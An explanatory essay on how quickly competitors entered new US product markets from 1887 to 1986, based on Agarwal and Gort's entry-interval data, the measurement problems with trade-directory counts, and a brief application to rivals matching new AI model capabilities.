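# How quickly competitors follow a new product: the US record from 1887 to 1986 and the spread of AI capabilities

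## What happens in a market after a new product appears

The first firm to sell a new kind of product usually has few or no rivals for a while, and in the United States this period became much shorter over the twentieth century. Agarwal and Gort (2001) studied 46 major products in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*. The average time from a product's first sale until competitors began to enter fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced from 1967 to 1986.

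A product's commercial introduction is its first sale, which can come long after it is invented or prototyped. Entry happens when a firm begins to make and sell a product that other firms already sell. Agarwal and Gort measured the entry interval, which is the time from commercial introduction to the start of entry.

### Four intervals in the life of a product

The entry interval is easy to confuse with the time from invention to commercial introduction, the time from introduction to wide use by buyers, and the life of a single model or brand. These four periods can differ greatly, as they did for the personal computer.

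Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007), in *Creating Growth in New Markets*, date the idea of a personal computer to the 1950s and the technology to build one to the 1960s. Nobody could buy one until 1974, when the Mark-8 and the MCM-70 came out. The personal computer therefore reached the market about two decades after it was conceived and more than a decade after it became feasible.

Competitors entered the personal computer market almost from the start. Two machines appeared in 1974, the Altair 8800 followed in 1975, and the number of firms reached as high as 93 before 1982. Sales took off only in 1982, eight years after introduction, when makers sold over 3 million machines, 291% more than the year before. IBM introduced its first PC in 1981 and withdrew that model in 1987, but people kept buying personal computers from IBM and other companies.

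So for one product, the answer to how fast things moved could be a decade or two, about a year, eight years or six years.

Readers are most likely to confuse entry by competitors with wide use by buyers, partly because economists call both "diffusion". In *A Model of Diffusion in the Production of an Innovation*, Gort and Konakayama (1978) define diffusion in production as growth in the number of firms that make a product, and distinguish it from the more familiar subject of how a product spreads among its users.

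A new product can have many makers while its sales are still small. Bayus and colleagues list 30 American markets with the years between first sale and sales takeoff. For the automobile, that period ran from 1890 to 1908. At one point in those years it had 233 makers, although annual sales averaged 0.3% of their eventual peak. The home video recorder, by contrast, never had more than six makers before its sales took off. The electric vacuum cleaner went on sale in 1911 and took 23 years to find a large market. Bayus and colleagues remark that anyone collecting the data in 1925 would have recorded it as a failure.

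In studies that compare the two dates, firms tend to enter a market before sales take off. Agarwal and Bayus (2002), in *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, examined 30 products and found a regular order in which sales start low, new firms enter, and then sales take off. Whether entry causes the takeoff is less certain. In *What Causes Markets To Take Off?* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Agarwal called price "unimportant" to the takeoff, whereas Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis had found, in a study of 31 consumer durables, that falling prices bring it forward. The 2007 study by Bayus and colleagues suggests that entry and price can't be treated as separate explanations, because entry pushed prices down and rapidly falling prices in turn discouraged new firms from entering. Whatever causes the takeoff, firms enter because they expect a market, often years before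 there is much of one, so a shorter entry interval doesn't prove that buyers took up new products any sooner.

### The five stages

Agarwal and Gort took their idea of when entry "begins" from a scheme that Michael Gort and Steven Klepper published in 1982. The scheme divides a market's history into five stages by net entry, which is the number of firms entering in a year minus the number leaving. Gort and Klepper used yearly counts of producers to date the stages.

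In Stage 1, the market has one seller, or at most a few. Stage 2 begins when net entry rises sharply, and the number of producers grows faster and faster, then more slowly. In Stage 3, the number levels off. In Stage 4, which economists call the shakeout, more firms leave than enter. In Stage 5, maturity, the number of producers may fluctuate from year to year, but it has no lasting trend until something fundamental disturbs the market again.

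Agarwal and Gort (1996), in *The Evolution of Markets and Entry, Exit and Survival of Firms*, followed 25 products through these stages up to 1991. They divided each product's yearly figures by that product's average over all its stages, so that markets with many firms wouldn't outweigh those with few. In the last three columns below, a value of 1 means an average year.

| Stage | Number of producers | Mean length in years | Firms entering | Firms leaving | Firms in the market |
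|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One or a few | 9.8 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 2, first part | Climbs at a growing pace | 13.7 | 1.77 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| 2, second part | Climbs more slowly | 5.8 | 1.50 | 0.94 | 1.39 |
| 3 | Levels off | 6.4 | 0.91 | 1.45 | 1.58 |
| 4, first part | Falls at a growing pace | 10.1 | 0.51 | 2.06 | 1.24 |
| 4, second part | Falls more slowly | 7.1 | 0.53 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| 5 (to 1991) | No lasting trend | 15.0 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 1.07 |

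(One can't subtract the "leaving" column from the "entering" column to get net entry, because each has its own average. Nor do the lengths add up to a typical lifetime, since many products skipped a stage, most often the plateau.)

The length of Stage 1 varied considerably among products. The mean was 9.8 years and the median was 7, so some slow products pulled the mean up.

During a shakeout, industry output generally keeps rising while the number of producers falls. Jovanovic and Tse (2006), in *Creative Destruction in Industries*, note that the surviving firms and some newcomers more than replace the capacity of those that leave. The change is mostly in the rate of exit. In the 25 markets of the 1996 paper, new entrants each year amounted to 6% of existing firms in Stage 3 and 5% in Stage 4, while the share of firms leaving rose from 7% to 11%.

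The American tire industry, a well-studied case, had its big shakeout in the 1920s. *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (Jovanovic and MacDonald, 1994) traces it to the Banbury mixer, a rubber-mixing machine that dates from 1916. The mixer raised how large a tire maker had to be to work efficiently, and in the paper's model, firms that failed to adopt the new technology had to leave. The number of cars sold does not appear to explain the exits. *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms* (Klepper and Simons, 1997) describes sharp shakeouts in the American automobile, television and penicillin industries as well.

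Agarwal (1998), in *Evolutionary trends of industry variables*, independently rebuilt the data for 33 products, nearly all of them from Gort and Klepper's original pool, and extended the counts to 1991. The number of firms rose and then fell, as expected, for 25 of the 33. The scheme is a fair guide to what comes next in a market, but it predicts the timing poorly. The number of firms making electric shavers peaked five years after the product's introduction and the number making outboard motors after 53 years, while the numbers making ball-point pens and video recorders had not peaked by 1991.

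### Why entry comes in a rush

Gort and Konakayama offered a simple account of Stage 2. Suppose that *N* firms could in principle make the product and that *n* of them already do. Every firm in the market is evidence to the others that one can make money there, which the two economists called the demonstration effect. So the chance that any given outsider enters in the next short period is not fixed, but grows in proportion to *n*. If *a* is the strength of this effect and *b* the rate at which existing firms leave, the number of producers changes according to

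d*n*/d*t* = *an*(*N* − *n*) − *bn*

The first term is the rate at which firms enter the market, and the second is the rate at which they leave. The number of firms therefore follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at *N* − *b*/*a*.

In an invented example with 100 potential producers, *a* = 0.005 and *b* = 0.1 per year, net entry is about 0.4 firms a year when only one firm is in the market, so the pioneer can expect to wait a couple of years or more for a competitor. When there are 40 firms, net entry is 8 a year. It then slows as fewer potential entrants remain, and the number of firms settles at 80. The product and the law stay the same throughout, so imitation alone can produce a slow start followed by a rush. Some of the slow entry in Stage 1 may therefore be due only to a shortage of examples to follow.

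Gort and Konakayama fitted a fuller version of the model to six products, including DDT, transistors and television receivers. The demonstration effect explained more of the entry than any other factor. The main deterrent to entry was the experience and goodwill that existing firms had built up, which put newcomers at a greater disadvantage the longer those firms had been producing.

The model has two gaps. With constant *a* and *b*, the curve never turns down, so something else must cause the shakeout, such as a change in technology like the one that hit the tire makers. The authors also left out Stage 1. Their data for each product start at about the point where entry takes off, or later where the records were incomplete. They noted that the length of Stage 1 "varies greatly" and suspected that institutions, including public policy, influence it more than anything that follows.

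### What the innovator gains from the first stage

That suspicion is one reason economists took an interest in Stage 1, but the larger reason is money. A firm without rivals can charge more than it could under competition, and it may recover what it spent on development. If rivals arrive quickly, buyers get lower prices sooner, but the reward for going first shrinks. Knowing how much time innovators actually get helps in judging whether firms have enough reason to innovate and whether patents last too long.

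How much that time is worth is a harder question. Lieberman and Montgomery, in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, review several decades of research on it. A longer lead before competitors enter does go with a larger market share for the pioneer, they conclude. The evidence on profit is thinner. In one large sample of businesses, pioneers were the more profitable for the first 12 to 14 years, and after that the followers did better. On survival the studies simply disagree: Golder and Tellis counted failures among 47% of the pioneers in 36 product categories, a review by other authors found no relation between order of entry and long-term survival, and studies of foreign firms in China found an advantage in being early. Lieberman and Montgomery put some of this down to definitions, since researchers do not agree on who counts as first. (Was Xerox a latecomer to copying machines or the pioneer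 of plain-paper copying?)

A long Stage 1 is therefore not always a good opportunity for profit. Vacuum cleaner sales did not take off for two decades, and during that time annual sales averaged 1% of their later peak.

### The interval that matters for AI developers

When a company releases an AI model that can do something no other model on the market can, its rivals are in much the same position as the competitors in Agarwal and Gort's data. Customers can buy the product, but it is uncertain how soon they will be able to get something comparable elsewhere. The time this takes limits how long the company can charge as the only supplier. It also limits how long the company's rules about who may use the capability, and for what, can have much effect.

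The other three intervals measure different things. The number of people who use a model measures adoption by buyers. The date on which a company retires a model in favor of its successor shows how long that model lasted. The time a research idea takes to become a working product comes entirely before the period Agarwal and Gort measured, so their finding gives no information about it. An idea can sit in the technical literature for twenty years and then draw competitors within months of the first sale, which is roughly what happened with the personal computer. The entry interval could therefore have fallen from 33 years to 3.4 whether development times shrank, stayed the same or grew.

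Even the entry interval fits AI imperfectly. Agarwal and Gort measured how long competitors took to enter markets that had not existed before. Lieberman and Montgomery distinguish products that are new to the world from new generations of existing ones, such as those of hard disk drives, game consoles and memory chips. Most new AI models are closer to new generations, because the companies that try to match them already have research staff, computers, customers and a model on sale.

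## How Gort and Klepper dated products and counted their makers

An entry interval runs from the first sale of a product to the time when competitors began to arrive in numbers. Both dates are hard to find for a product that went on sale in, say, 1900 or 1930. Gort and Klepper looked for them in the 1970s, when they compiled histories of 46 products, and Agarwal collected the counts of makers again in the 1990s. For some products, the two sources differ by years or even decades on when the market began. These differences matter a lot because any error in the date of first sale produces an equal error in the interval.

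### The 46 histories

The products include phonograph records, zippers, electric shavers, freezers, nylon, DDT, penicillin, computers, gyroscopes and guided missiles. Each history was meant to give yearly figures for the number of firms making the product, their output, their prices and the patents in the field, but most have gaps. When Gort and Konakayama needed complete figures on all four in 1978, only six of the 46 histories had them. Gort and Klepper reported the time from first sale to shakeout for 39 products but could follow prices up to that point for only eight, as Jovanovic and Tse point out in *Entry and Exit Echoes* (2009). The record is therefore much better on when firms entered than on the prices and output that might explain why.

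These are also products that succeeded. Agarwal and Gort call the ones in their own study "major" innovations, and a new product that failed after a year or never drew a rival was unlikely to have its history written. The interval therefore describes products that became established businesses, not how long a typical new product goes without competition.

Gort and Klepper's original set and the 2001 study that found the interval shrinking both cover 46 products, but almost certainly not the same 46. Gort and Klepper's counts stop in 1973, and the 2001 study covers innovations up to 1986.

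### Counting makers in a trade directory

The main source for the number of producers was the *Thomas Register of American Manufacturers*, a directory that lists firms under the products they offer. Each year's count is the number of firms under the product's heading in that year's edition. The change in the count from one year to the next gives net entry. Measuring entry and exit separately also requires comparing the firms' names, which Agarwal did for the later data.

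A directory like this covers private firms as well as publicly traded ones, which is a big advantage over company accounts. Researchers still use the Register for that reason. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Product Innovations by Young and Small Firms* (2019), for example, uses it to identify new products from both kinds of company.

According to Gort and Konakayama, Gort and Klepper supplemented the Register with other trade sources and letters to industry experts. They dated a product from its first sales, and they counted a firm as leaving when it stopped making the product, even if it went on making other things.

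With the yearly counts in hand, they had to find the year when net entry took off and Stage 1 ended. The answer depends on the shape of the series, and not on any particular number of firms. Suppose (these figures are invented) that a directory lists the following numbers of makers in a product's first ten years:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
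| Makers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 15 | 24 |
| Net entry | – | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

Net entry jumps in year 8, so Stage 2 starts there and the entry interval, which is the length of Stage 1, is seven years. The pioneer already had a competitor by year 3, so measuring the time until the first rival would give two years for the same product.

Real series are rarely this clean, and researchers can place the boundary a few years apart. For styrene, a raw material for plastics, Gort and Konakayama began their 1978 analysis in 1955, by which time they took entry to be under way. In the published Gort–Klepper figures, the takeoff comes in 1957 or 1958. An error of that size has little effect on an interval of two decades but would have a large effect on one of three or four years.

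### Phonograph records, from source to interval

Phonograph records illustrate the method well because they are among the oldest products in the set and appear in both versions of the data.

Gort and Klepper dated the industry's shakeout to 1923 to 1934 and placed its start 36 years after the first sale, which puts the first sale in 1887. Jovanovic and Tse also report that Stage 2 began 8.5 years before the middle of the shakeout. That midpoint is mid-1928, so Stage 2 began in 1920. Stage 1 therefore lasted 33 years, from 1887 to 1920.

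In Agarwal's version, which takes its dates from the Register, records went on sale in 1908. If Stage 2 still begins in 1920, Stage 1 shrinks to 12 years.

The 1920 takeoff date implied by the original data for records holds up reasonably well. Jovanovic and Tse searched Agarwal's yearly figures for bursts of entry, years when the entry rate rose far above its trend. The first two came in 1917 and 1921. Agarwal's count of record makers peaked around 1925, while Gort and Klepper date the start of the decline to 1923. Nearly all the disagreement is over who first sold a record and when.

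Agarwal and Gort seem to have kept the earlier date in their 2001 paper. The period in its title starts in 1887, and its average for the turn of the century, almost 33 years, is close to what the original dates give for phonograph records.

### Agarwal's rebuild

Agarwal's 1998 rebuild is a check on the original because she made new counts from the Register instead of extending the old ones. But she was not a complete outsider, since she earned her doctorate at the State University of New York at Buffalo, where Gort taught, and she thanks him for comments.

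Of the 33 products, 31 came from the original pool, and Agarwal added contact lenses and video cassette recorders to bring in more recent innovations. (Jovanovic and Tse mark five of the 33 as missing from the original set, including combination locks and radiation meters, so the two lists don't match name for name.)

Fifteen of the original 46 dropped out, for several reasons:

- Nylon, telemeters, computers and solar batteries had breaks in their series. Either the listing was missing from the Register or the definition of the product had changed substantially over the years.
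- DDT and cryogenic tanks were discontinued between 1973 and 1991.
- Agarwal replaced penicillin and streptomycin with a single broader group, antibiotics.
- She left out a few others for lack of time.

Most of these reasons have nothing to do with how fast competitors arrived, but the products missing from the rebuild include some of the most extreme cases. Fluorescent lamps had reached their shakeout two years after their first sale, so their Stage 1 lasted at most two years. Zippers took 63 years to reach a shakeout, and at most 38 of those years came after Stage 2 began, so their Stage 1 lasted at least 25 years. Without such products, the rebuild tests the middle of the range better than the ends.

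Twenty-four products allow a rough comparison between the year when Agarwal's count of makers peaked and the year when Gort and Klepper's shakeout began. For about half of them, the two dates are no more than three years apart. In some of the larger gaps, both counts could be right, because a market can shrink and later grow past its old peak. Gort and Klepper found the number of outboard motor makers falling from 1921 to 1923, while Agarwal, with counts up to 1991, put the peak in 1966. The gap for freezers is harder to explain, because the original histories show the number of makers falling between 1947 and 1957, while Agarwal has it peaking around 1956.

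### How far apart the opening dates are

The date of first sale also changed for products other than records. The table below compares the original dates with Agarwal's for the five products where the figures that Jovanovic and Tse reprint make this possible. The original dates are calculated as they were for records. The date for ball-point pens also depends on the assumption that the count ran to 1973, when the original series end.

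| Product | First sale, original histories | First sale, Register | Start of Stage 2, original histories | Stage 1 from original date | Stage 1 from Register date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonograph records | 1887 | 1908 | 1920 | 33 years | 12 years |
| Electric shavers | 1930 | 1937 | 1936 | 6 years | none |
| Freezers | 1934 or earlier | 1946 | 1934 | not known | none |
| Styrene | 1935 | 1938 | 1957 or 1958 | 22 or 23 years | 19 or 20 years |
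| Ball-point pens | 1945 | 1948 | 1955 | 10 years | 7 years |

(The last column mixes two sources, to isolate the effect of the opening date. Agarwal's own stage boundaries come from her own counts. Outboard motors, which she dates to 1913, are not in the table because the reprinted figures give only the years of their shakeout.)

The Register date is later every time. For shavers and freezers it is so late that, if it were right, competitors would have entered in large numbers before anyone had sold the product. Agarwal's fitted curve for the number of freezer makers starts at about 38 firms in 1946. A fitted curve can miss the first few years badly, but 38 is a lot of firms for a product that had supposedly just gone on sale. Gort and Klepper's category was home and farm freezers, so part of the gap may arise because the two versions count different things as freezers.

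A directory is likely to list a product late, because a firm must first sell the product, get into the directory, and have a heading to appear under. The earliest edition that Agarwal and Gort cite is from 1906, so the Register could not have recorded a first sale in 1887. This limit affects only the oldest products, which also have the longest reported intervals, so dating every product from the Register would make the decline in intervals over the century look smaller.

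How much smaller depends on how many products each average includes. If the earliest group had three products, moving phonograph records from 1887 to 1908 would by itself reduce the group's average by seven years.

### When the earlier date is the doubtful one

The earlier date may not always be the better one. Gort and Klepper dated television to 1929, but Jovanovic and Tse suspect a problem with that date. They prefer the work of the economist Zhu Wang, who used an industry yearbook and put the commercial introduction in 1947. They also point out that the government banned the sale of television sets during the Second World War.

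Gort and Konakayama's series for television receivers begins in 1946, when entry was already under way. Competitors therefore took up to 17 years to arrive if we count from 1929, but no time if we count from 1947. Nobody was allowed to sell a set during some of those 17 years, so the longer interval would be weak evidence of how hard television was to copy.

Both dates are defensible. Lieberman and Montgomery list several things a pioneer can be first in, including the technology, the introduction of a product and the development of a market. Somebody who sold a few primitive sets in 1929 was first to introduce the product, while the firms that sold sets to a mass market after the war were first to develop the market. Gort and Klepper date a product from its first sales, which gives the earlier date. Their rule avoids having to decide how many sales make a market, but a commercial false start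 can add decades to the interval.

This matters for the trend because historians have had longer to find obscure pioneers of old products. If researchers find the false starts of 1890 more often than those of 1970, early intervals will look too long compared with later ones. Searching only a directory makes them look too short. The intervals based on the original dates and the Register dates are probably best read as a range, which is 12 to 33 years for phonograph records.

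### Several sellers in Stage 1

Stage 1 often had more than one producer. Gort and Konakayama refer to "the original producers," in the plural, and Agarwal and Gort (1996) refer to "at most only several sellers." According to Jovanovic and Tse, the original data usually showed two or three producers at this stage.

Many more firms entered during Stage 1 than the word "monopoly" suggests. Across the 25 products of the 1996 study, 2,985 firms entered between the first sale and 1991, and 331 of them, or 11%, entered during Stage 1. That is about 13 per product, including the pioneers. A few crowded markets may account for much of the average, and some of the firms had left before others arrived.

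For phonograph records, the number of firms entering each year of Stage 1 averaged 28% of the number already in the market, and the number leaving averaged 11%. The entry rate in Stage 2 was almost the same, at 27%, but it applied to a larger number of firms. Adding 28% to a market with three makers means less than one new firm a year, while adding 27% to a market with 20 means about five. Agarwal and Gort set the Stage 1 percentages aside because there were so few firms at the start. For the same reason, the stage boundary makes more sense as a jump in the number of firms than as a jump in the entry rate.

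So a buyer in Stage 1 often had some choice of seller. The first firm may have lost its monopoly years before the interval ends, but a count of names can't show whether two or three sellers competed on price.

The dating problem may also affect the average length of Stage 1 in the 1996 study, which was 9.76 years with a median of 7. The study took its data from the Register, and all 25 of its products are among the 33 in Agarwal's rebuild. If the Register tends to record first sales late, the true averages are longer. The median is safer to use than the mean, because one badly dated product can shift the mean of 25 products by most of a year but will usually leave the median unchanged.

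### What a trade register can miss

The most obvious gap in the data is a missing first seller. A workshop that sold a few dozen units and closed may never have bought or received a listing, and after fifty years there may be nobody left to write to. Leaving it out makes the measured interval between the first sale and the rush of competitors too short. Missing an early rival usually does little harm, because one more firm in a quiet decade doesn't change the year of the rush.

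Imports can cause errors in either direction. The Register lists American manufacturers, so the count may omit a foreign company that exported its product to the United States. If that company was the first to sell the product, the recorded introduction is too late. If it was the first competitor, American buyers had an alternative before the recorded date, and the measured interval is too long.

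The directory also omits firms that make a product only for their own use. A television maker that produced its own picture tubes and sold none would have no reason to advertise them, but it would already know how to make them and could start selling them quickly. If it later did, it would appear as a new competitor in the year of its first listing, years after it had copied the product.

The listings record offers to sell, so a firm that has stopped production can stay listed while it sells its remaining stock. Agarwal and Gort mention this when they compare their results with figures from the Census of Manufactures, which show between 8.5% and 10% of firms exiting each year, against 8% in the Register. Recording exits late makes the population of firms look more stable than it was, but it has little effect on the measured length of Stage 1.

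Changes in names and definitions caused the most trouble in practice. Agarwal lost at least four products because of them, and they probably distort the dates of others that stayed in. The rebuild gives 1934 as the introduction of paints, but people had been buying paint for centuries, so the date must refer to a narrower type or to a heading that appeared that year. Antibiotics are dated 1948, but Gort and Konakayama's series for streptomycin, an antibiotic, starts in 1946, when firms were already entering the market. The date for the whole group should be that of its oldest drug, so 1946 at the latest, but the directory's heading gave a later one.

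A heading can also stay in use after a different product replaces the original. Agarwal could not separate patents for phonograph records from those for compact discs, so she ended the patent series after 62 years. Anyone counting firms must also decide whether the compact disc is a new product. If it is, the companies that pressed the first ones were pioneers, and a new interval starts with them. If it is only a new kind of record, they were late entrants to a market as old as the phonograph.

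## The fall in the time before competitors entered, 1887 to 1986

Across the 46 products in Agarwal and Gort's 2001 study, the time before competitors entered fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for 1967 to 1986. Agarwal and Gort call the tendency "systematic." They also discuss reasons why the interval might have grown over the century, as well as reasons why it might have shrunk.

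The evidence for the most recent part of the trend probably comes mostly from products that neither of the older data sets covers. Gort and Klepper's counts stop in 1973, and only one of the 33 products in Agarwal's rebuilt data set came out after 1966 (the video cassette recorder, in 1974).

### A halving about every 24 years

The average time before competitors entered fell from 33 years to 3.4, a factor of about 9.7. Calculating the rate of change requires a date for each average. The dates in the study's title span 100 years and its last group spans 20, so Agarwal and Gort probably split the century into five equal periods, starting with 1887 to 1906. The midpoints of the first and last periods would then be 80 years apart.

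Dividing by 9.7 is the same as halving about 3.3 times. Over 80 years, that makes one halving every 24 years, or a fall of 2.8% a year. As a formula, the average interval for products introduced in year *y* is

33 ÷ 2^((*y* − 1896.5) / 24.4) years

On this curve, the time before competitors entered is 16.5 years for products introduced in 1921, a little over 8 years for those introduced in 1945, and about 4 years for those introduced in 1970. More than four fifths of the total fall, measured in years, had happened by 1945.

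The curve only joins two averages, so it gives no basis for estimates outside the years between them. Extending it back to 1800 gives an absurd wait of more than 500 years for competitors, and extending it forward is no better justified.

### Whether the fall was steady

Two averages can't show how the interval fell from one to the other. It could have halved at a regular pace, fallen by the same number of years every decade, or dropped all at once.

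The 25 products in Agarwal and Gort's 1996 study help here because most of them reached the market in the middle of the century. By the dates Agarwal lists, they were introduced between 1908 and 1974, with an average of 1940. The table compares the actual length of their Stage 1 with the lengths that two simple paths from 33 years to 3.4 years would give for products with the same introduction dates.

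| | Mean, years | Median, years |
|---|---|---|
| Actual length of Stage 1 | 9.8 | 7 |
| If the interval halved every 24 years | 10.6 | 8.6 |
| If it lost the same number of years every decade | 16.8 | 15.4 |

Only the halving curve comes close. This makes a steady proportional decline more believable than a straight-line one, but it doesn't independently confirm the trend, because one of the two economists collected the data for both studies and many of the products are probably the same.

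These dates come from the *Thomas Register*, which tends to list products late. Moving all 25 dates five years earlier would lengthen the actual average to 14.8 years, compared with 12.2 on the halving curve and 18.7 on the straight line. The curve would still fit better than the line, but by a smaller margin.

A single change in business conditions could also look like a trend. Suppose something had kept competitors out of every market until 1920 and then stopped. Competitors would have followed products of 1890, 1900 and 1910 after 30, 20 and 10 years, although conditions had changed only once. Such an event may have contributed to the long waits at the start of the century. It can't account for the later part of the fall, from about 10 years for the mid-century products to 3.4 years for those of 1967 to 1986.

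The times for individual products differ widely from the curve. By the original dates, competitors entered 22 or 23 years after styrene came out in 1935, about twice the time the curve gives for that year, and six years after electric shavers came out in 1930, about half the time the curve gives. So the year a product came out is a poor predictor of how long its pioneer had before competitors entered, even if the average fell as regularly as the curve suggests.

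### Faster entry within the first stage

The 1996 study contains another sign of acceleration. For each of the 25 products, Agarwal and Gort give the number of firms entering per year, at each stage, as a share of the firms already in the market. In the earliest stage on record, this share averaged 31% for the 14 products introduced before 1947 and 52% for the 11 introduced later.

For a product that skipped Stage 1, the earliest stage on record is a later one, which muddies the comparison. Nine products went through all five stages, and among these the difference is larger:

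| Product | Introduced | Entrants per year in Stage 1, as a share of existing firms |
|---|---|---|
| Phonograph records | 1908 | 28% |
| Polariscopes | 1928 | 10% |
| Oxygen tents | 1932 | 31% |
| Artificial Christmas trees | 1938 | 14% |
| Radiant heating baseboards | 1947 | 33% |
| Antibiotics | 1948 | 75% |
| Guided missiles | 1951 | 50% |
| Heat pumps | 1954 | 39% |
| Rocket engines | 1958 | 80% |

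Each of the five later products had a higher rate than any of the four earlier ones. If the date of introduction made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. The test is crude and covers very few products, and the other 16 include exceptions. Outboard motors, introduced in 1913, had an entry rate of 64% in their earliest recorded stage, whereas jet engines, introduced in 1948, had a rate of 20%.

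Agarwal and Gort set these percentages aside because they are based on very few firms. Still, although the directory often listed products late, this is unlikely to have created the pattern. A late listing leaves out the first years, when the fewest firms enter, and so makes entry look faster. The oldest products probably lost the most years this way, yet they are the ones for which entry looks slow.

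### How much depends on a few old products

The earliest average is the least reliable. If Agarwal's 33 products are sorted into twenty-year periods, the technical products are spread unevenly across the century. A product is "technical" here if its industry employs many research staff.

| Introduced | Products | Technical products |
|---|---|---|
| 1887–1906 | 0 | 0 |
| 1907–1926 | 5 | 3 |
| 1927–1946 | 15 | 8 |
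| 1947–1966 | 12 | 9 |
| 1967–1986 | 1 | 1 |

Agarwal and Gort must have had more products than this in the first and last periods, since they report averages for both. But their 46 products are only 13 more than the 33. Even if they kept all 33 and all 13 others fell into the first or last period, those two periods would contain about 15 products between them.

Phonograph records are almost certainly among the oldest products. Their interval is 33 years using Gort and Klepper's date of first sale, but 12 years using the directory's. The table shows how the shorter interval would change the earliest average and the halving time, depending on how many products that average covers.

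| Products in the earliest group | Earliest average becomes | Interval then halves every |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 years | 44 years |
| 2 | 22.5 years | 29 years |
| 3 | 26 years | 27 years |
| 5 | 28.8 years | 26 years |
| 10 | 30.9 years | 25 years |

The interval still falls by a factor of at least 3.5 in every row. The date used for records has only a small effect on the speed of the decline, unless their group contained few or no other products.

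The table keeps records in the earliest group whatever their date, although a product first sold in 1908 would belong in the next group. Moving records there would barely change the earliest group's average, provided that the group contained other products, because the 33-year interval for records is about equal to that average.

A small error in the recent average matters as much as a large one in the early average. If the average time before competitors entered had been 4.4 years instead of 3.4 for the products of 1967 to 1986, the halving time would rise to 27 years. It would rise to the same figure if the average for the oldest products had been 26 years instead of 33. An error of one year is easy to make with a yearly directory, so "about ten times shorter" fairly describes the result, but the true factor could easily be seven or thirteen.

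### More electronics and more missiles

The kinds of products also changed. The oldest on Agarwal's list include combination locks and electric blankets, and the newest include rocket engines and nuclear reactors. If competitors have always moved faster in high-technology industries, a growing share of high-technology products would lower the average interval even if the interval for each kind of product stayed the same.

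The share of technical products in the list rose too little to explain a ten-year fall in the average time before competitors entered. Three of the five products from 1907 to 1926 are technical (60%), as are nine of the twelve from 1947 to 1966 (75%). A rise of 15 percentage points changes the overall average by 15% of the difference between the two kinds of product. For this to lower the average by ten years, technical products would have to attract competitors 67 years sooner than the others.

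However, this calculation classifies products roughly, by the research staffing of their whole industry in 1987. Phonograph records therefore count as technical because of their industry's staffing a century after Gort and Klepper's date for the first record. The classification also doesn't separate military products from other technical ones. Guided missiles, jet engines, radar antenna assemblies and rocket engines make up a third of the products from 1947 to 1966. The government was often the customer for products like these and could pay several companies to develop the same thing, so competitors might have arrived quickly for reasons that wouldn't apply to a household appliance.

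The later products still have higher entry rates when military goods are excluded. Among the nine products that went through every stage, leaving out missiles and rockets lowers the average for the later products from 55% to 49%, which is more than twice the 21% for the earlier ones. Heat pumps and heating baseboards, which are neither military nor technical, both attracted entrants faster than polariscopes, oxygen tents or artificial Christmas trees. These five civilian products, none from a research-heavy industry, are a small sample, but they show the same pattern as the rest.

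Some older products also attracted competitors quickly. Bayus and colleagues studied the introductory years of 30 American markets and found large differences in how much of the competition consisted of new entrants. The share was large for compact disc players and cellular telephones, as the trend would suggest, but also for radios, which reached American homes in the 1920s. The average wait for competitors fell over the century, and very long waits may have become rarer.

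### Products that no competitor had entered yet

A study of how long competitors took to enter can include only products that eventually had competitors. This limit affects recent products far more than old ones. Agarwal's counts stop in 1991, so a product introduced in 1900 could be in the sample even if competitors took 90 years to enter, but one introduced in 1985 could be included only if they entered within six years. If competitors entered ten years after a 1985 product, the average would omit that long interval.

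Leaving out products that did not yet have competitors can by itself create a large apparent decline. Suppose the true average stayed at 33 years throughout the century, with the same chance every year that competitors would begin to enter. Suppose also that new products appeared evenly between 1967 and 1986, and that the sample included only those with competitors by 1991. Their average interval would be about seven years. Most of the apparent fall from 33 years would come from leaving out the slower products.

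The mid-century products are evidence against a constant true average of 33 years. Under the same assumptions, products introduced in 1940 would average about 19 years, because competitors had half a century to enter before 1991. The 25 products in Agarwal and Gort's 1996 study, which had an average introduction date of 1940, averaged 9.8 years. A constant true average of 33 years also doesn't bring the recent figure all the way down to 3.4 years.

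If waits were already short by 1967, leaving out the slow products hardly changes the average. A true average of four years would appear as about 3.4 in such a sample. The correction would be large if waits had not fallen, so the evidence from the middle of the century matters more than the recent average on its own. The choice of products also affects the average, because researchers looking for "major" innovations from the 1970s and 1980s will tend to think of those that had already become crowded industries.

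The trend also does not show what share of new products ever attracted competitors. That share could have risen or fallen over the century without changing the average wait for the products that did attract them.

### Other measures of speed

Researchers have looked for acceleration in several other intervals, with mixed results.

The time followers take to enter a market after its pioneer is the measure closest to the entry interval. Vakratsas, Rao and Kalyanaram (2003) found that followers entered faster in newer product categories. Lieberman and Montgomery likewise conclude that competitors seem to react sooner than they once did. Their conclusion covers both rivals who imitate the pioneer's product and rivals who replace it with a different one, as personal computers replaced minicomputers. Agarwal and Gort, by contrast, counted only firms that entered the same market.

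Lieberman and Montgomery also cite 1981 work by Edwin Mansfield, in which imitators had duplicated 60% of patented innovations within four years of their introduction. If the chance of duplication was the same every year, the average wait was about 4.4 years. That is not far from Agarwal and Gort's 3.4 years for products of roughly the same era, though Mansfield measured the time until somebody duplicated a particular innovation, and they measured the time until firms began to crowd into a whole market. His result supports the low recent average but can't show a trend, because there is no comparable figure for 1900.

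Bayus (1998) looked for a shortening in the lifetimes of personal computer products and found none. This doesn't contradict the trend in entry, because how long a product stays on the market is a different measure from how long it takes competitors to enter. The study also covers a single industry that began in the 1970s, too late to show what changed over a century.

Van den Bulte's *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* (2000) measures how quickly US buyers took up 31 electrical household durables from 1923 to 1996, using the time a product took to go from one level of ownership to a higher one. A product that reached 5% of households in 1946 took an estimated 13.8 years to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual ownership. For one that reached 5% in 1980, the estimate is half that, 6.9 years.

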